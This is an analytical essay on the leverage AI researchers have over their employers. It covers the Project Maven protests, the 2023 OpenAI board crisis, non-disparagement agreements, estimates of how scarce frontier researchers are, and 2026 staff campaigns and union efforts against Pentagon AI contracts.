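### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse video from military drones, and Google was one of its contractors. After Google's role became public in March 2018, employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (Fortune, 2018).

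Nearly 4,000 Google employees, about 5% of the workforce, signed a petition against the company's Pentagon contract, and about a dozen resigned. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. More than 1,000 academics signed a separate petition.

On 1 June a Google executive told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out technology whose purpose was to injure people. The employees did not get everything they had asked for. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that Google would keep working on Maven until the contract expired in 2019 and would continue other work with armed forces.

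The employees still made Google give up something it had wanted, which most of the atomic scientists never managed with the government. Conceding was fairly easy for Google because the contract was small by its standards and it depended on the goodwill of consumers and recruits. The Pentagon lost Google as a contractor, but other companies, including Palantir, continued the work, much as the Draper Laboratory kept designing missile guidance after MIT gave up the lab.

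### Belfield's explanation

In 2020 Belfield attributed Maven and other recent successes to the influence AI researchers had gained as a community of experts whom governments consulted and as workers whom companies found hard to replace.

AI researchers attended the same few conferences, published on the same free websites and mostly agreed that AI's social effects were their concern, which made it easier for them to act together. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over a laboratory it had set up with an arms company. KAIST soon promised not to work on autonomous weapons.

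AI researchers had some bargaining power as workers. Companies had to maintain their products continuously and could not easily do so with few staff, and high pay suggested that demand for researchers exceeded supply. But few technology workers belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements stopped many from speaking publicly even after they left. A small British survey found that 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers generally.

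Belfield also described military AI as a negotiation between the government, company managers and employees. The government and managers seemed to have assumed that their agreement was enough, and had not prepared for employees who could block it.

He expected the researchers' influence to shrink somewhat but not disappear. Universities were training more people, and newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might be less united. Companies might also need fewer highly skilled staff once they moved from research to routine products. He left open whether demand would grow faster than supply. His cases came from a period of unusual activity, and he said little about what employers would do once they came to expect protests.

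### Why later protests won less

Later studies tried to count what Belfield had described through examples. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) found 25 collective actions involving AI among more than 300 reported in the technology industry between 2010 and 2020. Ten of the 25 opposed particular company contracts. Their definition of AI workers included drivers managed by algorithms as well as engineers, so the total is not a count of protests by scarce researchers.

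Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, searched American newspapers for protests and other political acts by Google and Microsoft employees, including those who acted alone. He found 153, with a peak in the late 2010s. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22%. Working conditions were the most common cause, at 28%, while war and the Palestinian cause together accounted for 14%. Abdalla acknowledges that newspapers may have lost interest after 2020, so the decline in reports doesn't prove that protests declined.

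He also argues that protests became less successful because companies changed their methods. They punished more activists; in April 2024, for example, Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins against its cloud-computing contract with Israel. Companies also signed contracts that barred them from cancelling in response to pressure from workers. Such clauses weaken protests because executives would have to break the contract to give in.

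Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, likewise notes that resistance to military work seems to have lessened, but still regards AI workers as able to influence international politics. She proposes ways to help them reflect and organise, but does not test whether these would work.

In February 2025, less than seven years after making its weapons pledge, Google removed from its principles the list of uses it would not pursue, which included weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another executive, defended the new principles in a blog post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In 2019 Hassabis had advised researchers to "vote with their feet" if they disagreed with a company's aims.

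The employees of 2018 won a promise that Google could withdraw on its own, whereas the atomic scientists had got civilian control written into a law that only Congress could repeal. A company's promise is easier to get than a law, but to keep it, employees must be able to organise again whenever management wants to drop it.

### The OpenAI board crisis

AI company staff used their leverage most fully in a dispute unrelated to weapons. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, by four votes to none. Sutskever, by then chief scientist and a director, had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating poor conditions for developing AI safely. The company's president, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest.

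By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave credible. According to PYMNTS, the signers said Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) reports that Microsoft owned the supercomputers OpenAI used, held a licence to OpenAI's technology, and had agreements that let it place 20 of its own employees inside the company. Researchers normally lose access to their employer's computers and technology when they leave, but OpenAI's staff could probably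 have resumed much of their work quickly at Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or starting a rival.

The staff, the investors and Microsoft also had a financial interest in the same outcome. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Thrive was still going ahead with the purchase on the assumption that Altman would return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. A Fortune writer (2023) understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the employees' letter.

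Finally, the board could do what the letter asked, because the four people who had voted to remove Altman could vote to restore him. They did not need a foreign government's consent, whereas the atomic scientists' goal of international control had required Stalin's. Refusing could have left the board in charge of a company with almost no staff. According to Fortune (2026), Sutskever later testified that he had changed sides to keep OpenAI from being destroyed.

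It is less clear whether all 747 people would have left. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked" in a Business Insider interview quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. A commenter on *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an online post, recalled that some colleagues had doubts about the letter but signed under overwhelming pressure. The board had to act before it could find out how many would leave, and losing even half the staff would have crippled OpenAI.

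The crisis is strong evidence that a united staff can overrule the people legally in charge of a company, but weaker evidence that scientists can make a company safer or more cautious. Sutskever was probably OpenAI's most eminent scientist, and safety was among his reasons for removing Altman, but almost nobody followed him. The staff used their leverage to restore Altman as chief executive, which the largest investor also wanted.

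### Leaving without speaking

Employees who left OpenAI on their own were in a much weaker position. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that departing staff had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. According to a passage Willison quotes, they could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. Companies usually take back only shares that an employee has not yet earned, and Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called the threat "egregious and unusual".

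In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave former employees seven days to sign. When one asked for another week to consult a lawyer, a company representative repeated the deadline. Altman apologised and wrote that he had not known about the threat to take back equity. Leaked documents then showed that he and other executives had signed papers containing such terms, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements because of bad publicity, without any threat to stop work.

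On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI, and six remained anonymous, TIME reported. They argued that because governments did not yet supervise the companies effectively, current and former staff were among the few people who could hold them to account. They asked companies to stop banning criticism, to set up anonymous ways of reporting risks, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

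The signers asked for protection for speaking out, because resigning alone had achieved little. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned that spring after losing confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, as Quartz reported, and had refused to sign the exit agreement even though he expected to lose his shares. Sutskever left in May, and OpenAI soon disbanded the team researching how to control very powerful AI. Their departures attracted attention but left fewer people inside the company who shared their concerns.

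The companies did not adopt the letter's principles as a whole. In September 2025 California passed a law protecting some employees of frontier AI companies who report catastrophic risks. The letter probably helped bring the issue to legislators' attention, though they had several other reasons to act.

### Does equity tie researchers to their employer?

Researchers who own shares in their company lose money when its value falls, so equity should discourage them from making demands that would lower it. For a researcher with $10 million in shares, dropping a small contract that lowers the company's value by 0.1% would cost $10,000, while a delay to its main product that lowers its value by 20% would cost $2 million. Equity is therefore only a slight obstacle to a campaign like the one against Maven, but a large one to a campaign for slower development. In November 2023, equity helped the campaign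 to bring Altman back, because employees expected their shares to lose value if he stayed away.

Shares give employees the strongest reason to stay at a company before they can sell them. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Valuation Reaches $500 Billion, Topping Musk's SpaceX* (2025). More than 600 people sold an average of roughly $11 million each, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Reaped $6.6 Billion in Pre-IPO Stock Sale*. Employees had to hold their shares for two years before selling, so many who had joined after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could sell for the first time.

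Someone with $11 million in the bank can afford to resign, like the officials with independent means whom Weber thought best able to risk their posts. The payment that kept a researcher at the company for two years can also support them after they leave. But many sellers probably kept some of their shares, and people who stay can expect more, so a sale weakens the financial incentive to stay but doesn't remove it.

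## How scarce frontier AI researchers are

Researchers who can afford to resign have leverage only if their employer would struggle to replace them. Estimates of how many people have scarce AI skills range from about 200 in China to more than half a million in the United States. They differ so widely mainly because they cover different jobs.

### The whole AI workforce

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, produced the largest estimate. It defined AI development jobs as those that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to building AI systems, from design and training to deployment. To measure demand, CSET used a machine-learning program to find these jobs among American job postings. It estimated supply from a dataset of employee profiles. It found 331,445 postings in 2025 and about 519,000 people doing this work in March 2026, less than 1% of American employment.

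That is about 64 postings a year for every 100 workers, which suggests strong demand, though employers also advertise when someone leaves. But the definition is too broad to show who has leverage, because it covers both an engineer who adapts an existing model for an insurance company and one who plans the training of a new model. If the first engineer resigns, the insurer has a very large pool of possible replacements.

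### Conference authors

*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026, examined a more select group. It treated researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as the field's top talent. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and the study covered more than 10,000 of those authors. "Chinese origin" here means that a researcher took a first degree in China.

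| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors of Chinese origin | 46% | 57% |
| Share of Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |

The 2022 edition used a much smaller random sample, so small changes between the two years may mean little. In the 2025 sample, the United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers, while China had a net loss of 1,729. Ma and Yang think more Chinese graduates are staying in China because its AI industry offers more jobs and American visas are harder to get.

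An American company that lost researchers could therefore look for replacements among thousands of published authors, though many of them live in China. But a good paper does not show that its author can train a leading model. The count also misses people whose employers keep their best work secret. Google had the most authors in the count in 2022, and Peking University had the most in 2025. This may be because Chinese universities improved, Google published less, or both.

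### Company staff

The frontier companies' own staff are more likely to include people whom those companies would miss. Anthropic had 300 employees in late 2023, according to The Information. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on the company's filing for its stock market listing, reports that it grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026.

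OpenAI's size is less certain. Fortune (2026) relayed a report in March that it had about 4,500 staff and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. An organisation chart by Palazzolo, in *OpenAI*, still showed roughly 4,500 in July, which is surprising for a company hiring so quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, warns that a newly published staff count may be months old. Comparisons between companies are also rough. Epoch AI counts only Google's main AI division, so it leaves out the kind of support staff it includes for OpenAI.

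Most of these employees are not researchers. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorted the jobs that companies were advertising in early March. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%.

These percentages describe the people a company wants to hire next, and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. They probably understate the share of researchers among existing staff, because sales hiring had grown sharply only in the previous year. They also exclude people whom a company approaches privately. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave homemade soup to OpenAI researchers he hoped to recruit, according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese market for AI staff.

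### Recruiters' guesses

The smallest estimates come from recruiters. A headhunter named York told 智能涌现 that only 200 people in China could lead large-scale pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. A recruiter at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said the company had a few hundred people on its list when it began pursuing core researchers in 2024. Another headhunter said each large company had 10 to 20 people earning more than 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) a year.

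A fourth recruiter estimated that only about a dozen Chinese companies could still afford heavy pretraining, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). If York's 200 people were spread evenly across 12 companies, each would have about 17, within the range of 10 to 20.

This agreement is only weak support. Recruiters deal with the same companies and hear the same rumours, and none of these people explained how they counted. They also have a commercial reason to make talent sound scarce.

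Even if York is right, he may be describing a shortage of opportunities more than a shortage of ability. Someone can learn to manage a training run on 10,000 chips only at a company that has 10,000 chips and is willing to trust a beginner with them. A company that let more of its engineers share responsibility for a run would soon have more people who could lead the next one. A company worried about a walkout could do this in advance, though it would have to accept a few more mistakes.

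### What high pay measures

The most publicised evidence of scarcity is pay. In 2025 news reports said Meta had offered leading researchers signing bonuses as high as $100 million. 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, sets out the conflicting accounts. Sam Altman of OpenAI said publicly that Meta was making offers, and Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann confirmed them and called the sums cheap compared with the value companies created. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus.

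Some later figures are even harder to check. 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, cites press reports of pay packages worth up to $300 million over four years, but warns that such numbers are inflated. In November 2026 the investor Jason Calacanis said on a podcast that a new computer science graduate had been offered $40 million in stock over four years. 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) repeated the claim and said the offer came from Anthropic, but the story remains hearsay.

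Anthropic's accounts are more reliable. The company spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month, according to Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026). IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026) reports that about $1.1 billion of that was stock. The average covers salespeople as well as researchers, so it shows that Anthropic pays very well in general but not how much more it pays the people it would find hardest to replace.

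Junior researchers also earn a lot. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) put typical pay for a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Pay in China is rising quickly. An algorithm researcher at a large Chinese company told 智能涌现 that ordinary researchers there now expected at least 2 million yuan (about $300,000), twice as much as a year earlier.

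A researcher can be highly paid without being hard to replace. 宁明亮Seerning argues that companies bid according to how much they would lose if a rival hired the person. Pay can also reflect the cost of mistakes. One full training experiment on a large model can use tens of millions of yuan's worth of compute, sometimes more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million), so a researcher who prevents one failure can save several times his salary.

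Small differences in skill can produce large differences in pay at a company that spends as much on compute as Anthropic. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If one researcher could save 1% of that and the next-best candidate 0.9%, the first would be worth about $100 million a quarter and the second about $90 million. Anthropic could sensibly pay the first up to about $10 million a quarter more, even though replacing them with the second would hardly slow its work.

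High pay shows that these skills are uncommon, since companies would not have to bid so much if thousands of applicants could do the work equally well. But pay also reflects how much money is at stake, and it can fall without anyone becoming less skilled. 宁明亮Seerning expects the pay premium to move whenever a different part of model-building becomes the bottleneck, and to shrink if the companies paying it run short of cash.

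### How quickly companies replace people

Researchers call the choices behind a successful model its "recipe". It includes the model's size, the mix of training data, the order of the training stages and many small tricks. Some of this is tacit knowledge that people learned by watching experiments fail, so a competitor can get it fastest by hiring one of them.

Zhou Chang, who had led Alibaba's pretraining of models that handle images and video as well as text, moved to ByteDance in the second half of 2024. 智能涌现 credits him with quickly improving ByteDance's work on such models and laying the groundwork for Seedance, its successful video model. Some knowledge moves before anyone changes jobs, because candidates describe their team's methods in interviews.

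This helps a company replace people as well as compete. If an employer loses the person who knows how to prepare data for a huge training run, it can look for someone at a rival who has done the same job and may be available almost at once. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, announced on 27 July 2026 that she was leaving because of exhaustion. Two days later, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), reports emerged that she was joining OpenAI to lead a research program.

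Outsiders can also rediscover methods without hiring anyone. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and several competitors released their own within months. Epoch AI gives both examples but expects companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute to stay behind. Even a developer that learned a rival's methods on the day of release might need three months to train its own model.

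Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also indicate how long catching up takes. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best of them at cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Evidently, many capable people outside the leading American companies know how to build a model that good.

The lag is only a rough guide to how long it would take to replace key staff. Open-weight developers usually have less compute, which slows them down, but they can train on the leaders' outputs, which speeds them up. By contrast, a leading company that lost its key staff would keep its computers, code and partly trained models, but it might have no one ahead of it to copy.

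### Companies that lost senior staff

OpenAI has had to replace departing staff more than most AI companies have. By August 2026, nine of its 11 founders had left, and about 50 researchers and engineers had gone to Anthropic and Meta in the previous year, according to 钟. Yet two of the four frontier models that Epoch AI tested for speed that September were OpenAI's. OpenAI might have progressed faster with its original team, but it could clearly manage without most of them.

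Turnover at Meta was even higher. 宁明亮Seerning cites data showing that the company hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Kabir writes that one recruit, whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, left after a year. Meta could find new people, but the totals don't show whether they were as good as the ones who left.

In China, ByteDance's Seed team, which builds the company's main models, lost nearly 70 technical staff within a year. About 30 of them joined Tencent, where they filled gaps in the engineering behind model training, according to Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026). A recruiter told the outlet that ByteDance's losses looked dramatic partly because its AI workforce was so large.

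Small companies find it harder to absorb such losses. Thinking Machines lost four co-founders in a year, and it had fewer people who could take over their work than a larger company would. But nearly all these departures happened one at a time or in small groups, so they don't show how a large company would cope if a whole team left on the same day and refused to train its successors.

Anthropic's growth suggests that newcomers can become useful quickly. At least 4,360 of its 5,300 employees, or 82%, had joined in the 21 months before the count, and more if any of its 2024 staff had left. Its researchers' median tenure was 0.8 years, according to figures cited by 宁明亮Seerning. The investor Paul Kedrosky separately estimated tenure across all employees at about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026).

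By contrast, nuclear weapons designers thought a newcomer needed five years to become useful. The comparison makes AI researchers look somewhat easier to replace than they are, because many of the AI companies' new researchers had already learned the work at a rival. An employer would find it much harder to replace its researchers if those at rival companies were refusing to work too.

### A worked headcount

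The table gives a rough estimate of how many people at Anthropic are hard to replace. It multiplies the company's headcount by the share of staff who do research, then by the share of researchers whose loss would delay a model. The 12% research share comes from Anthropic's job advertisements, and we include higher shares because advertisements probably understate it. No company publishes the second share, so the 3%, 5% and 10% are assumptions.

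| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 5,300 | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| Share who do research | 12% | 18% | 25% |
| Researchers | 636 | 954 | 1,325 |
| Share of researchers whose loss would delay a model | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| People whose loss would delay a model | 19 | 48 | 133 |

The low figure is close to the 17 people per company that the Chinese recruiters' guesses imply, and the high figure is seven times as large. If five companies each had a similar group, they would have roughly 100 to 660 such people in total. Companies differ in size, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

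The middle estimate does not mean that any one of the 48 people could hold up a model. Suppose they cover 12 specialties, with four people in each. Anthropic could lose one person from every specialty, 12 in all, and still have three experts in each field. But if all four data specialists left together, it might have to postpone the next training run. A small team that knows something nobody else in the company knows can therefore have more leverage than a larger group of eminent researchers in different fields.

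### How long the scarcity lasts

The scarce people are those who have recently made the main decisions in a very large training run, or who maintain systems that the next run depends on. There are probably dozens of them at a large frontier company and several hundred worldwide. Other AI researchers are valuable, but an employer can usually replace any one of them.

A company could probably replace one member of this group within a few months by promoting a colleague or hiring from a rival. Replacing a whole specialist team might take six months to a year, since the company would have to recruit people, let them learn its systems and perhaps repeat a training run. These estimates are judgments based on how quickly competitors have copied one another. Automation of AI research could shorten these times.

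A six-month delay would be short for a weapons program but could be expensive for an AI company. Anthropic's reported revenue for the first half and first nine months of 2026 implies third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, or $5.7 billion a month. If a late model cost it 5% of that revenue, a six-month delay would cost about $280 million a month, or $1.7 billion in total, as much as it spent on its entire staff in the third quarter. AI researchers may therefore have considerable leverage even though they are quicker to replace than bomb designers.

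A few dozen people at one company could easily meet and agree on a demand. They would put the most pressure on their employer if their colleagues refused to fill in for them. In October 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described some of the best-known researchers as already leading a revolt inside frontier companies.

Slowing the whole industry would be much harder than slowing one company. If 48 researchers left Anthropic for OpenAI, Anthropic might fall behind, but OpenAI would gain their knowledge. To slow the industry, several hundred people at competing companies would have to refuse the same work, and Chinese developers could still continue.

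Researchers' moves between companies make such an agreement a little more plausible. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* lists 33 publicly reported moves by 31 researchers among five American and British frontier laboratories between January 2025 and August 2026. Each of these researchers could probably approach former colleagues at a rival laboratory.

But the group may be getting less united as it grows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned his staff that more and more people are joining for the money rather than the company's mission, according to 新智元. Those recruits would have less reason to give up pay for a cause, and they could replace colleagues who quit over one.

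## Staff campaigns against military use of AI, 2026

In 2018 Google's employees had to persuade only their employer to drop Project Maven, a fairly small contract. In 2026 the Pentagon asked all its AI suppliers for the same broad terms. Employees who opposed those terms also had to worry about rival companies, which could supply what their own company refused.

### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic

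By early 2026 the Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had loosened its usual conditions for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts, which would leave the law as the only limit on what the military could do with a model.

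On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the later court opinion.

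Hegseth at first claimed that military contractors had to stop using Claude even in work unrelated to the Pentagon, but he backed down on that point. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over Google's own Pentagon deal, argues in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that the claim had already done damage by making businesses unsure whether the government would punish them for using Claude.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different legal provisions. In California, a federal judge found over the summer that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. In the other case, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work (Huamani,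 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

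### Support from rival companies

While Amodei was considering the ultimatum, employees at Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It asked the two companies' leaders to jointly refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous killing. The signers thought the Pentagon was telling each company that the other would give in, a strategy they wrote "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

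By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed the letter, some anonymously, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The Google signers were less than 0.1% of the nearly 200,000 people its parent company employed. The OpenAI signers were about 0.9% of its staff, which press reports that March put at roughly 4,500. Both shares were well below that of the Maven petition, but the 2026 letter had signers from two competing companies.

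In March the nonprofit Protect Democracy organised an amicus brief (a filing in which outsiders advise a court) supporting Anthropic's lawsuits. The signers worked for Anthropic's competitors and argued that Anthropic's technical and policy concerns were legitimate. Eighteen came from Google DeepMind, according to Turner, who recruited eight of them. He also encouraged Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models, to sign. Google did not file its own brief, although Microsoft did.

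The New York Times, in a report that Turner quotes, found that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018. Google researchers' signatures on the brief revived that worry. A former official said some in the administration feared Google might sign a contract and then back out again.

### The contracts OpenAI and Google signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It said the contract protected the same two limits Anthropic had insisted on. Some analysts concluded that the wording left wide loopholes.

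Google signed a classified agreement on 27 April. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that hours earlier, more than 600 employees had publicly asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. Google accepted that it could not veto particular uses and agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. The agreement's ethical limits were phrased as what "should not" happen, which Turner considers non-binding and weaker than OpenAI's terms.

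xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon also accepted similar terms, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Anthropic was the only company that had refused.

### Turner's campaign inside Google DeepMind

In January, after federal agents shot and killed two people, Turner began trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to immigration agencies. He widened the campaign when the Pentagon started pressing AI companies. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but that losing one or a few people who were hard to replace might change Pichai's mind. He chose Dean, who in 2018 had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

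About 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed a petition asking Dean to act. Several senior employees told Turner they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai. Turner avoided a plan that needed several people to threaten to resign together, because Pichai could offer a few of them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, and the rest would then doubt one another and stay.

Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract language so Dean would have something definite to ask for. The draft ruled out profiling people who were not specific targets and autonomous targeting without human control, but allowed uses such as missile defense. Dean, as chief scientist, would appoint a review body to advise on contracts. If executives overrode it, Google would have to disclose this to its AI staff in a yearly report. To make the plan easier to accept, Turner gave the cloud division two of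 the body's seven seats and limited any delay to ten days.

Turner and Dean had lunch on 17 March. Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body, and Turner has not disclosed what else they discussed. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred Turner to colleagues, who liked the proposal but expected an answer to take months. Google signed before Turner received an answer.

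Turner resigned. When he published his account in July, he knew of one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Dean left Google on 5 August, the day Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. Turner welcomed Dean's exit but acknowledged that no public evidence connected it to the Pentagon contract.

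Before Google signed the agreement, senior managers told Turner that leadership shared his concerns and would not accept "all lawful use". Afterwards Hassabis told staff that the company's AI principles had not changed, and that Google had to work with democratic governments. According to Turner, the test was whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Hassabis also doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis, and preferred to influence decisions by taking part in them.

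Outsiders can't easily check Hassabis's position, because he may have prevented worse terms that nobody has published. Turner replies that Hassabis was present for all these decisions and did not obtain a single binding limit. Turner also infers from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave. That is plausible, but Dean could have made the threat and still failed to get stronger terms.

### Liguori's resignation

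Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on AI for routing electricity more efficiently. She objected to Google's cloud contract with Israel as well as its work for the Pentagon. She stopped working the day after the April agreement became public, using sick leave and holiday. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she resigned in October and urged colleagues in a letter to "stay human".

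Liguori also published DeepMind's employment contract for researchers, which barred them for life from sharing negative opinions of the company. She said she had found no other frontier AI company with such a restrictive clause. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), DeepMind began looking at changing existing contracts after the publicity. In 2024, bad publicity also led OpenAI to release former staff from its exit agreements.

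### The union drive in London

On 5 May DeepMind employees in Britain asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that they hoped to form the first union at a frontier AI company. According to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026), the CWU said the employees wanted to stop Israel and the US military from using Google's AI.

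CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that 98% of the union's DeepMind members who voted had supported the request for recognition. The figure excludes staff who had not joined the union, so it is a poor guide to opinion in the whole office. On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that this opened a period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If the talks failed, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to require recognition.

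The unions applied to the committee in November, and staff had not yet voted as of 1 December. Steinhorn reported that the union would negotiate for about 1,200 London employees if more people voted for it than against. If half of those employees voted, 301 votes would be enough. Organisers hoped for a turnout above 50%, which would make it harder for the company to argue that the union represented a minority.

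Supporters want a collective agreement that lets employees refuse projects for ethical reasons, especially work on technology for automated killing or surveillance. DeepMind argues that the union could negotiate only on matters such as hours and holiday. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that the company had already described the request in May as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday".

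The company is probably right about what the law can force it to discuss, because Britain's statutory procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to add other subjects. Winning the ballot would therefore give staff an organisation and a way to negotiate with the company, but they would still need leverage to get a right to refuse projects. Such a right would protect individuals but not necessarily stop a project, because Google could assign the work to someone else or to its American staff.

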